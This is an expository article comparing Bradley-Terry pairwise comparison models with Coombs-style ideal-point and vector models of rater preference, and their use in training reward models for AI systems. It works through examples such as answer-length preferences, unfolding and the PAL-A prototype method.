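# Ideal-point models and pairwise comparison models of rater preferences

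## What do the two kinds of model assume about a rater?

Ideal-point models and pairwise comparison models are statistical models of preference. Both start from records of a person choosing between two things. Psychologists and statisticians developed them between the 1920s and the 1950s, using material such as handwriting samples, foods and political candidates. AI developers now use them to turn people's judgments into a training signal.

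The two kinds of model explain disagreement between raters differently. Suppose two people see the same pair of items and choose different ones. The comparison model that AI developers typically use gives each item one true score, so it attributes the disagreement to a random influence on at least one of the choices. Under an ideal-point model, the two people may like different things, and neither has made an error.

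### How comparisons train an AI system

A developer asks people, called raters, to read a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. The developer then uses many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a number, its score or reward, so that the responses raters picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. The scores are used to train the policy, the AI system that will answer users. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that training will therefore encourage whatever behaviour the reward model encodes.

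Using the scores without changing the policy takes less work. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) used this method with up to 40 candidate responses per prompt in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

Some newer reward models write an assessment before they give a verdict. *IRPM* (2026) contrasts these "generative" models with scalar models, which output only a number and are still commonly trained with a formula from 1952. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also describes using that formula as typical practice, with a single scalar reward derived from many annotators' judgments.

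### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry

The formula has an older cousin. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from one observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting many times and does not always give the same answer. Each specimen produces an impression of excellence, and the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, the specimen's scale value S. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In his simplest version, Case V, all specimens have the same spread of impressions σ and the two impressions fluctuate independently, which gives

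$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The √2 is there because two impressions fluctuate and not one.

So far, the model describes one person's inconsistency. To apply it to many judges who each compare every pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions across the group also follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. That condition is quite restrictive for anyone who wants to apply the model to people with different tastes.

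The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it in 1929 for chess. Each item i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and the chance of choosing i over j is i's share of the two worths. If the score rᵢ is the logarithm of the worth, the same thing reads

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

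If one response scores 2 and another scores 1, the model gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring response, because the difference is 1 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters. In training, each choice adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the loss, so a choice to which the reward model gave 73% adds 0.31, while one to which it gave 27% adds 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

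The Bradley-Terry model can fit traditional preference data well. Bradley reanalyzes a taste test with 372 judgments of four versions of a product. The estimated worths of two versions are 0.519 and 0.108, which implies that tasters should prefer the first in 83% of comparisons between them. They preferred it in 112 of 140, or 80%.

Reward modelling involves many more items than a taste test, and far fewer judgments on each. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with chatbot arenas, in which people compare whole AI systems. One arena had 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons, plenty to estimate a score for each system. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, and responses that the policy has yet to write appear in none, so developers do not estimate each response's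 score independently. Instead, a language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a network learns to map embeddings to scores. Such a score can rise with the length of a response, fall with it, or peak somewhere in the middle, depending on the comparisons used for training.

Sun and colleagues also describe what a developer assumes about raters when using the formula this way. Every response has one fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases is a new random draw from a logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair (draws from a normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead). Taken literally, these assumptions imply that a rater who has picked the shorter answer fifty times in a row is no more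 likely than anyone else to pick the shorter one next. Barreto and colleagues write that training without regard to who made which choice is similar to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average.

### Coombs and the ideal point

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop his alternative at Harvard in 1948–49 and published it in 1950. Tversky (1992), a former student of his, describes the basic idea in the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*. People and items are points in the same space, whose dimensions are attributes of the items. Each person's ideal point is the position that person likes best, and the person prefers item A to item B if and only if A is closer to that point.

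Answer length makes a convenient one-dimensional case. Imagine three raters whose ideal answers to some question run to 100, 200 and 400 words, and three responses of exactly those lengths. Let a response's score for a rater be minus the squared distance from the rater's ideal, with distance in hundreds of words:

| Rater's ideal length | Score of the 100-word response | Score of the 200-word response | Score of the 400-word response |
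|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| 200 words | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| 400 words | −9 | −4 | 0 |

Each row shows single-peaked preference, meaning that liking is highest at one position along the attribute and declines steadily in both directions. Raters may disagree about which response is best, but this pattern limits how they can rank the responses. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and single-peaked preference along length rules out the two that put the response of middle length last. Such restrictions make it possible to recover the positions of raters and items from rankings alone, by a procedure that Coombs called unfolding.

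An ideal-point model assumes more than single-peakedness. If a rater's ideal answer is 200 words long, single-peakedness implies that they prefer 200 words to 300 and 300 to 400. It doesn't determine whether they prefer 100 words to 400, because those lengths are on opposite sides of the peak. An ideal-point model also assumes that the rater prefers whichever answer is closer to the ideal, which here is the 100-word one. Someone who would rather have too much explanation than too little could have single-peaked preferences that violate this distance rule, at least if the model measures distance by raw word count.

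Tversky notes that the peak is plausible for only some attributes. Nearly everybody wants more money and less pain, but most people prefer an intermediate level of temperature, risk or political conservatism, and they differ over which level. Coombs later tried to derive the peak from a more basic principle, that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". Answer length fits this principle fairly well, since each further paragraph tends to add less information than the last and make the reader more impatient.

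Coombs's rule, as stated, has no randomness in it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a method for fitting reward models to individual users, give the probabilistic form:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = h\big(d(y,a)^2 - d(x,a)^2\big)$$

Here a is the rater's ideal point, d is distance, and h is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. If h is the logistic curve, the rater who wants 200 words picks the 200-word response over the 100-word one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. This is the same calculation as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, where the scores also differed by 1. Chen and colleagues point out that an ideal-point model with a logistic curve is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is based on distance.

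### The vector model

There is another old way to let raters differ, and it has no ideal points. Tucker (1955), in *Description of Paired Comparison Preference Judgments by a Multidimensional Vector Model*, described paired comparisons with it. In a vector model each rater u has a weight on each attribute, and the score of a response is the weighted sum of the amounts of the attributes in it:

$$r_u(y) = w_{u1}\,\varphi_1(y) + w_{u2}\,\varphi_2(y) + \dots + w_{uK}\,\varphi_K(y)$$

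In the vector model, a positive weight means that more of the attribute always helps, and a negative weight means that more always hurts. Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005), in *VIPSCAL*, sum up this principle as "the more, the better" and contrast it with the ideal-point model, which assumes optimal amounts. They also plot one judge and four items, A, B, C and D, at the same coordinates under both models. The judge's order of preference is C, B, A, D if the plot is read by distance, but C, D, B, A if the judge is read as a vector.

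If length is the only attribute, a vector model can represent a rater who wants the shortest answer (negative weight) or the longest (positive weight), but not one who wants 200 words. Any nonzero weight ranks either the shortest or the longest response highest, and a weight of zero makes all lengths equally good.

Several recent methods for personalised reward models have this form. Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model learns the attributes φ from all raters' data together and then fits only the weights for a new person. They tested it on artificial raters who either like or dislike each of 13 features, including length, so none of the 8,192 possible raters prefers an answer of medium length. The signs of the weights also matter a lot. Eldagla and colleagues compared a version that allows negative weights with an earlier method, LoRe, that does not, using artificial users who were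 assigned tastes that were often opposite. With a single shared attribute, the signed version predicted 89% of held-out choices, while LoRe predicted 51%, about the level of chance.

The attributes in these models are learned features, though, and a neural network could in principle learn "closeness to 200 words" as one of them. We can work out algebraically how much this would reduce the difference between vectors and ideal points.

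### Three separate choices

A developer who picks a preference model makes three decisions, and the usual labels run them together.

The link function is the curve that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of choice. Chen and colleagues require only that it be strictly increasing and treat the two options symmetrically, so that h(z) = 1 − h(−z). Thurstone uses the normal curve, and Bradley and Terry use the logistic; neither choice assumes anything about what raters want. The choice between them makes little difference in practice. Bradley reports very similar results from both and cites a comparison on typewriter carbon papers.

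A model must also assume a shape for the score along an attribute. Cooper and Nakanishi (1983), in *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences*, varied only this shape, keeping the logistic link and treating each set of judges as a homogeneous group with one common score. For 143 employees choosing among pay plans that differed in salary, vacation and retirement benefits, a vector score explained 83% of the variance in the log-odds of the choices and an ideal-point score explained 88%, which was not a significant improvement. For salt and sugar in the brine of canned green beans, the vector score explained 24% and the ideal-point score 40%, a highly significant improvement. The ideal-point score still left most of the variance in the brine study unexplained, but the pattern is what one would expect, since people usually want more money but can have too much salt. The ideal points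 in both studies belonged to whole groups, so an ideal-point model need not give each person their own.

The remaining decision is whether raters share one score for each item, which a Bradley-Terry model does not require. In an example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet's roast in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no significant difference between the diets. When the same formula was used with separate worths, or scores, for each judge, the differences were clear, and they came from the judges' disagreement.

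Shape and sharing can be crossed, and nearly any link function could go with any of the cells:

| Shape of the score | All raters share one score | Each rater has their own |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The usual reward model | The two pork judges in Bradley |
| More always helps or always hurts | Pay plans in Cooper and Nakanishi | Barreto and colleagues; Eldagla and colleagues |
| One peak | Green beans in Cooper and Nakanishi | The ideal-point version of PAL, by Chen and colleagues |

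When people compare "Bradley-Terry" with "ideal point" models in work on AI feedback, they usually mean the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in two ways. If the ideal-point model predicts raters' choices better, the gain may come from the peaks or just from letting raters differ, which a vector model also does. Only a comparison between the two lower cells of the right-hand column can separate these two explanations.

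## How are raters' ideal points recovered from their comparisons?

An analyst cannot observe ideal points directly and has to infer them from the raters' choices. In Coombs's original problem, the positions of the items were unknown too. His method is easier to follow if we first look at how known positions produce rankings.

### Unfolding four responses

This example adds an 800-word response to the earlier 100-, 200- and 400-word ones and measures length in hundreds of words beyond the shortest, which puts the responses at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Under the distance rule, a rater's choice from any pair depends only on which side of the pair's midpoint their ideal point is on. The four responses make six pairs, with midpoints at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 and 5. These midpoints divide the line into seven intervals, and all raters whose ideal points are in the same interval rank the responses identically.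 The table labels each response by its position, so 1-0-3-7 is the ranking of a rater who likes the 200-word response best, then the 100-, 400- and 800-word ones.

| Rater's ideal point | Pair whose midpoint is at the left edge | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0-1-3-7 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 1-0-3-7 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 and 3 | 1-3-0-7 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 1 and 3 | 3-1-0-7 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 0 and 7 | 3-1-7-0 |
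| 4 to 5 | 1 and 7 | 3-7-1-0 |
| above 5 | 3 and 7 | 7-3-1-0 |

There are 24 ways to rank four responses at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. Only eight are single-peaked, because last place must go to a response at one of the two ends, third place to one of the two ends of what remains, and second place to one of the last two responses (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). If raters always prefer the response closer to their ideal point, only seven rankings are possible. This rule excludes 1-3-7-0, because a rater would need an ideal point below 2 to prefer 1 to 3, and above 3.5 to prefer 7 to 0.

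Now suppose the analyst has rankings from a large group of raters and knows nothing about the responses, not even their lengths. Only two responses come last in any ranking, so they must be the ends of the line. Exactly one ranking starts with each of them, and these two rankings are mirror images, 0-1-3-7 and 7-3-1-0. They give the order of the responses, although not which end to call left. The other five rankings fit between them in only one sequence where each ranking becomes the next by swapping two adjacent responses. That sequence also gives the order of the raters, with ties between raters in the same interval.

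The middle ranking in the sequence, 3-1-0-7, also gives information about distance. It occurs because the midpoint of the inner pair (1 and 3) comes before the midpoint of the outer pair (0 and 7). That happens when 1 + 3 is less than 0 + 7, or equivalently when the first gap, 1 − 0, is smaller than the last gap, 7 − 3. If the longest response had 450 words and sat at 3.5, the outer midpoint would be at 1.75 and would come first. Raters between 1.75 and 2 would then rank the longest response third and the shortest last, the order that was impossible before. The other six rankings would stay the same. The analyst can therefore tell from the rankings alone which of the two gaps is larger.

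These are gaps on the raters' own scale, which need not be the word count. If each doubling of length were an equal step on that scale, the four responses would be evenly spaced, the two middle midpoints would coincide, and neither telltale ranking would occur. If a group often ranks the responses 400, 200, 100, 800, that is therefore evidence against such a scale.

The method is called unfolding because each ranking is like the line folded at the rater's ideal point. If the line were a string held up at that point, with both halves hanging down together, the responses would appear from top to bottom in the rater's order of preference. The analyst has to unfold these rankings to recover the line. Coombs called the individual rankings I scales and the common line the J scale. Hettmansperger and Thomas, in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding* (online 2025), identify the main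 difficulty, which is that the same I scale can come from several different J scales. In the example, six of the seven rankings fit either spacing of the responses, so the analyst can compare the gaps only if the group includes raters whose ideals are between 300 and 450 words.

Even a complete set of rankings only loosely constrains the spacing of the responses. Responses at 0, 1, 100 and 102 would produce the same seven rankings as those at 0, 1, 3 and 7, because the first gap is still smaller than the last and the size of the middle gap doesn't affect which rankings of four responses can occur. Adding responses adds comparisons between gaps, which narrows the range of possible spacings.

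### More than one attribute

If responses differ in technicality as well as length, each response is a point on a plane. The positions equally far from two responses form a line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. With three attributes this boundary is a plane, and with more than three it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. Each comparison places the rater's ideal point on the preferred response's side of the boundary. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into cells, each corresponding to one ranking of the responses, and a rater who has compared every pair has an ideal point in one known cell.

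Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use a formula of Coombs's to count the cells. If Q(n, D) is the number of possible rankings of n responses in D dimensions, then

$$Q(n,D) = Q(n-1,D) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,D-1), \qquad Q(1,D)=Q(n,0)=1$$

Adding the nth response creates a pair with each of the n − 1 earlier ones. Each pair adds a boundary that splits Q(n − 1, D − 1) of the existing cells in two. For four responses on a line, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 rankings, as in the table. It gives 18 on a plane and all 24 in three dimensions. Ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but only 46 can occur on a line and 916 on a plane.

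The restriction disappears once the space has at least n − 1 dimensions. Language model embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more, and for almost any 1,001 responses in a 1,000-dimensional space, every possible ranking is consistent with some ideal point. An ideal-point model in the full embedding space therefore rules out very little. To predict anything from a modest number of choices, the model needs either a space with fewer dimensions or some other limit on where the ideal points can be.

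### Raters who waver

Raters sometimes make mistakes. If a rater picks 1 over 3 and later picks 7 over 0, no ideal point on the line fits both answers, and unfolding in its original form cannot handle this. Probabilistic versions add randomness, but they differ in where they add it.

Zinnes and Griggs (1974), in *Probabilistic, Multidimensional Unfolding Analysis*, apply Thurstone's idea to distances. In their model, the items and the rater's ideal point vary around average positions according to normal distributions, and the rater picks whichever item is closer to the ideal point at that moment.

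De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo (1986), in *The Wandering Ideal Point Model*, keep the items still and let only the ideal point move. On each comparison the rater's ideal is a fresh draw from a normal distribution around an average μ. If the spread σ is the same in every direction, the chance of picking x over y is the chance that the draw falls on x's side of the boundary:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(y,\mu)^2 - d(x,\mu)^2}{2\sigma\, d(x,y)}\right)$$

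The numerator is the same difference of squared distances used in the logistic form of the ideal-point model, but here it is divided by d(x, y), the distance between the two responses. The two formulas can agree quite well when the responses are far apart. For example, if a rater's ideal averages 200 words with a spread of 100 words, the wandering model gives the 200-word response a 69% chance of being preferred to the 100-word one, and the logistic form gives it 73%.

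The wandering model and the logistic form disagree about responses that are nearly alike. Between responses of 100 and 110 words, the wandering model predicts that the rater will choose the longer one 83% of the time. This is because the rater's ideal is above 105 words on 83% of occasions, and the rater always chooses the response closer to the ideal, even when the two differ by only ten words. The logistic form predicts 55%, which seems much more believable for a person who isn't counting words. AI training data contain many pairs of similar responses, since both often come from the same policy. This is a practical reason to prefer the logistic form, or a model in which the perceived positions of the responses also fluctuate.

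With any of these models, a computer searches for the positions that make the observed choices most probable, so the analyst no longer sorts rankings into a sequence.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Such a search can end in a useless answer, called a degenerate solution. Many unfolding programs look for positions whose distances reproduce each rater's ranking, and they may convert the ranks into whatever distances fit best. If the program puts every response at one point and every rater at another, all the distances are equal. As long as ties don't count as errors, the measured error is then zero whatever the rankings are, so the map contains no information about them. Statisticians guard against this by penalising maps in which a rater's distances hardly vary, or by taking the positions of the responses from some other source.

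A model of choice probabilities is less likely to settle on a map where all distances are equal. Such a map gives every choice a probability of 50%, which adds 0.69 to the loss per comparison, and any map with some predictive value does better. But the estimates can still grow without limit. A rater who always picks the shorter response could have an ideal length anywhere below the lowest midpoint between two compared responses. Under the logistic form, the fit keeps improving as the ideal moves further below that midpoint, even to lengths that no response could have. The analyst has to prevent this by limiting or penalizing the size of the estimates.

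Other ambiguities remain however many comparisons there are. If the positions of the responses are unknown, the analyst can shift, rotate or mirror the whole map without changing any prediction. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, note that multiplying all squared distances by a constant also leaves the ranking and the ideal point unchanged. But if a logistic curve turns distances into probabilities, a larger constant predicts more consistent choices. A large constant may then mean that the rater cares a lot or makes few mistakes, and the analyst can't tell which from the choices.

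Sometimes comparisons can't recover part of the ideal point. If all the responses lie on a plane and the rater's ideal point is above it, the height adds the same amount to every squared distance and cancels out of every comparison. The choices depend only on the point of the plane directly below the ideal point. The missing height doesn't matter until the policy writes a response that is off the plane.

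*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case. Suppose each available response has one unit of a single attribute and none of the others, so that one is purely funny, another purely detailed and a third purely warm. A rater whose ideal has equal amounts of all the attributes is equally far from every response, whether that amount is small or large, so comparisons among these responses can't show how much of the attributes the rater wants.

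### How few comparisons are enough

An analyst can locate a rater's ideal point with few comparisons when the responses' positions are known and the rater prefers whichever response is closer in straight-line distance. Sorting 100 responses without any assumptions takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. If the responses lie on a line, their 4,950 pairs have at most 4,950 distinct midpoints, so at most 4,951 rankings are possible. Each comparison shows which side of a pair's midpoint the rater is on, so an analyst who always picks the pair with the median remaining midpoint can find the rater's ranking in at most 13 comparisons.

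Jamieson and Nowak extend this to more dimensions, where no such simple halving exists. Their algorithm takes the responses in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before asking the rater to compare the new response with an old one, it checks whether the boundary between the two passes through the cell where earlier answers place the rater. If it doesn't, the algorithm infers the answer instead of asking. The cell shrinks quickly, so once k responses are in place, the chance that earlier answers don't settle a given comparison is of order D/k². The next response has k possible comparisons, so it requires about D/k questions on average. Adding these up over n responses gives a total of order D log n, assuming that all possible rankings are equally likely.

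The analyst saves comparisons by choosing which pairs to ask about. If the pairs are picked at random, almost all of them are needed to determine the exact ranking, because the rater's cell has at least D sides and the sample must include the pair that defines each side. With 100 responses on a plane, a random half of the 4,950 pairs determines the ranking with a probability of at most about 25%. Most preference datasets for AI have fixed pairs that nobody chose for a particular rater, so recovering an exact ranking would likewise take almost all the pairs. An exact ranking is a demanding standard, though. A developer usually cares about the error in the remaining pairs, and Jamieson and Nowak also show that a correct ranking of m randomly chosen responses leaves an expected error there of order D/m².

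Rater errors increase the number of comparisons needed. If a repeated question gets an independent answer each time, the algorithm can ask several times and take the majority, which raises the total to order D log² n. But a single rater may repeat the same mistake, and then asking again doesn't help. To compare responses i and j in that case, Jamieson and Nowak ask the rater about third responses k that probably fall between them. If the rater prefers i to k and k to j, that counts as a vote for i over j.

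The algorithm was tested on human judgments of the similarity of 100 audio signals, with each signal in turn treated as the rater. It queried 14.5% of the pairs with a two-dimensional map and 18.5% with a three-dimensional one, and the resulting rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31% and 29% of pairs. Most of that error came from assuming that two or three dimensions and a straight-line distance describe how people judge, rather than from asking few questions, since the maps, which used all the data, disagreed with the judgments on 23% and 21% of pairs.

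### Learning the distance as well

Distances in a language model's embedding may not match what raters care about. Two responses may be far apart because one uses British spelling, and a true response may be close to a false one. An analyst can keep the ideal-point model and learn the distance measure from the comparisons along with the ideal points.

The usual choice is a Mahalanobis distance, which replaces the plain sum of squares by

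$$d_M(x,a)^2 = (x-a)^\top M\,(x-a)$$

Here M is a symmetric D × D matrix that never yields a negative squared distance. Its diagonal entries set how much each coordinate counts, and the others let coordinates interact. Plain distance cannot represent such interactions, as in Xu and Davenport's example of a shopper whose preferred shoe material depends on the price.

Learning M and the ideal point together looks awkward, because the formula multiplies the two unknowns. Subtracting one squared distance from another helps:

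$$d_M(x,a)^2 - d_M(y,a)^2 = x^\top M x - y^\top M y + (x-y)^\top v, \qquad v = -2Ma$$

The term that contains the ideal point twice is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is linear in M and the new unknown v. If raters could report exactly how much closer one response is to their ideal point than the other, the analyst could solve a system of linear equations for M and v and then compute a from them. When raters only say which response they prefer, a computer searches for the M and v that best fit their choices, which is still a well-behaved problem.

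The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of unknowns. M has D(D + 1)/2 independent entries and v has D, so a single rater's model has 65 unknowns in 10 dimensions and 501,500 in 1,000 dimensions, which would take far more comparisons than anyone will answer. Canal and colleagues therefore let all raters share one M while each keeps a separate ideal point. With 1,000 raters and 1,000 dimensions, each rater then needs about 500 comparisons for a share of M and another 1,000 for the ideal point. The number of comparisons per rater falls from order D² to order D. If M depends on only r directions in the space, it should fall further, to order r.

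One test of a distance shared by all raters used the colour preferences of 48 people, each of whom had compared all pairs of 37 colours. The colours were points in a three-dimensional space that colour scientists designed so that equal distances look equally different. A model that used distances in this space predicted choices markedly worse than one that learned its own shared distance, which depended mostly on lightness. So a distance that describes how different two things look may not describe how differently people like them, and the same caution applies to distances between embeddings. With plenty of comparisons, learning a separate distance for each person predicted choices better still, which suggests that the 48 people did not share one. With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, the shared distance had a slight advantage.

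A fitted ideal point in the middle of an attribute's range may reflect a real peak in preference or an attribute missing from the data, and the model's output looks the same in both cases. Xu and Davenport's test on graduate admissions is an example. They compared 100 applicants to an engineering department, assuming that the department preferred those with fellowships to those it merely admitted, and both to those it rejected. The fitted ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06, above the scale's maximum of 4.0, but scored 158 on the verbal part and 162.5 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance test with a maximum of 170 on each part. A department is unlikely to prefer those scores to higher ones. Xu and Davenport explain that many rejected applicants had better test scores than some fellowship holders, because the decisions also depended on things that were not in the data.

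A different fitting method would not remove the remaining need for D comparisons per rater. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each rater makes D or fewer comparisons and the responses are in general position, the analyst learns nothing about M, even from infinitely many raters who report exact differences.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let M be a single number m, and let each rater, with ideal point a, report how much closer the response at 0 is than the response at 1. The reported difference is m(1 − 2a). A report of 0.5 fits m = 1 with an ideal point at 0.25, but it also fits m = 10 with an ideal point at 0.475. Each additional rater adds one equation and one unknown, so more raters don't determine m here. Wang and colleagues find an exception when the responses fall into groups that each occupy only a few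 dimensions, such as different categories of product. A few comparisons per rater can then help determine the distance within a group, and the analyst can combine enough of these groups to recover the full distance.

### PAL-A

Both lines of work require more comparisons per rater than AI developers can usually collect, since a rater might supply a few dozen comparisons and an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. PAL-A, the distance-based version of PAL, avoids this requirement by restricting which ideal points raters can have.

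Chen and colleagues build their model from three parts. The first is a map f, a neural network that takes the embeddings of a prompt and a response and returns a point in a new space, where the model measures ordinary straight-line distance. The map is typically a two-layer network on top of a language model, and the developer can leave the language model unchanged or train it along with f. The map serves the same purpose as M but is more flexible, because it can bend the space as well as stretch it.

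The second part is a set of K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which are ideal points that belong to no rater in particular. The third is a list of K weights for each rater. Rater i's weights are positive or zero and add up to 1, and the rater's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes:

$$a_i = w_{i1}\,p_1 + \dots + w_{iK}\,p_K, \qquad r_i(y) = -\big\lVert f(y) - f(a_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here the input to f includes the prompt, but the formula omits it. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues note that their "reward" is a cost because they leave out the minus sign.

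In PAL-A, each rater has one ideal point for all prompts. A rater may want two words in reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" and two pages in reply to a question about its constitution, so the map has to place both replies close to that rater's ideal point. A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt and replaces distance with a measure of angle. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A can take more engineering work.

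Training starts from random values and repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons from different raters.
2. Compute each of these raters' ideal points from the current weights and prototypes.
3. Pass both responses and the ideal point through f and measure the two squared distances.
4. Compute the loss from their difference, so that it is large when the rejected response is closer.
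5. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights of the raters in the batch to reduce the loss.

Suppose there are two prototypes, at 100 and 400 words, and the map leaves length unchanged. A rater with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 175 words. In hundreds of words, the squared distance from this ideal is 0.56 for a 100-word response and 0.06 for a 200-word response. A logistic curve converts the difference into a 62% chance that the rater picks the longer one. If the rater picks the shorter one, the loss is 0.97, and the training algorithm shifts some weight to the 100-word prototype. It also moves the prototypes and the map slightly, which affects all the other raters. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and summing to 1. In an experiment with summaries, Chen and colleagues gave the weights a learning rate fifty times that of the two-layer network so that raters could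 move between prototypes early in training.

For a new rater, the developer freezes the map and the prototypes and uses the same loop to fit only the rater's weights. With two prototypes, the only unknown is a single number, the rater's position on the segment between them. Before the new rater has compared anything, the developer can use the average of the existing raters' weights.

Researchers have to guess the number of prototypes, and if they guess too low, the model can place a prototype between true ideal points and predict choices less accurately. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters, each with one of three ideal points in a two-dimensional space. With one prototype, the model put it near the centre of the three points and correctly predicted 72% of held-out choices. With two, it recovered one of the true points, put the other prototype between the remaining two, and predicted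 84%. With three, it recovered all the points and predicted 91%.

### The bounds and their price

Chen and colleagues prove how well PAL-A predicts new choices in a simplified case where the map is linear. Distance after a linear map is a Mahalanobis distance, so this is the model of Canal and colleagues with prototypes added. With N raters who make m comparisons each, the expected loss exceeds that of the best model of the same kind by at most the following amounts, ignoring constants and logarithms:

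$$\text{free ideal points: } \sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DN}{Nm}} \qquad\qquad \text{prototypes: } \sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}}$$

Each numerator is roughly the number of parameters to learn. The distance has D² parameters, the K prototypes have KD, and each rater has K weights in place of D coordinates. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. When N is at least of order D², the comparisons needed to learn the distance and prototypes are spread over enough raters that the second bound shrinks to √(K/m). Each rater then needs to make on the order of K comparisons instead of D, which is a 200-fold reduction with five prototypes and 1,000 dimensions.

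This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Wang and colleagues, which depends on each rater's ideal point being free to move to fit any distance. Raters who must share five prototypes don't have that freedom, so even a few choices from each carry information about the distance. The assumption about prototypes, rather than a better algorithm, reduces the number of comparisons needed from each rater.

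The other conditions are hard to meet. A 512-dimensional embedding would require about 260,000 raters. With 1,000 raters, learning the distance alone would still take on the order of 260 comparisons per rater, far more than K. In their summary experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the shared parts on ten raters, so this theorem does not explain whatever accuracy they got there. The proof also assumes that the compared responses are independent and spread evenly over a sphere in the embedding space. Two answers to the same prompt are usually much closer together than that, and how well the bound holds under such clustering is an open question.

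For a new rater the bound has two separate terms:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The second falls as the new rater makes more comparisons, and again on the order of K comparisons are enough. The first depends only on how many raters took part in training, so a developer can reduce it only by adding more raters, not by asking the new rater or the original raters more questions.

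Both bounds compare PAL-A with the best model with K prototypes, and even that model is bad for some raters. Because the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the model can only place ideal points inside the convex hull of the prototypes, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the model will not generalise to new raters whose ideal points lie outside the hull.

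If the prototypes are at 100 and 400 words, a rater who wants 800 words is placed at 400, and more comparisons can't raise the estimate. This rater prefers an 800-word answer to a 400-word one, but the model predicts the opposite with probability near 1. A rater can also be outside the hull without having extreme preferences. If one prototype is short and plain and the other is long and technical, longer answers on the segment between them are always more technical, so a rater who wants a long, plain answer is off the segment. K prototypes span at most K − 1 dimensions, so in a space with many more dimensions nearly every possible ideal point is outside the hull. PAL-A relies on real raters being close to it anyway.

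Held-out choices from the original raters are a poor test of this, because training fits the prototypes to those raters. A developer would have to recruit new raters from groups missing from the training data and look for people whose loss stays high however many comparisons they make. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes as such people arrive, but leave that to future work.

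## What can each model express that the other cannot?

An ideal-point model can represent a rater who wants 200 words, but a vector model with length as its only attribute cannot. The difference comes from the squared length term that appears when the ideal-point model's squared distance is multiplied out.

### The squared distance, multiplied out

Let y stand for a response's list of coordinates and a for a rater's ideal point. The sum of the squares of y's coordinates, its squared norm, is written ‖y‖². Then

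$$-\lVert y-a\rVert^2 = 2\,a\cdot y \;-\; \lVert y\rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert a\rVert^2$$

The last term cancels out of every comparison, as it did with the Mahalanobis distance. The first term is an ordinary vector score in which the rater's weights are 2a. The middle term adds an attribute, the squared norm, to which every rater gives a weight of −1. An ideal-point model with D coordinates is therefore a vector model with D + 1 attributes in which raters may differ on all the weights except the last.

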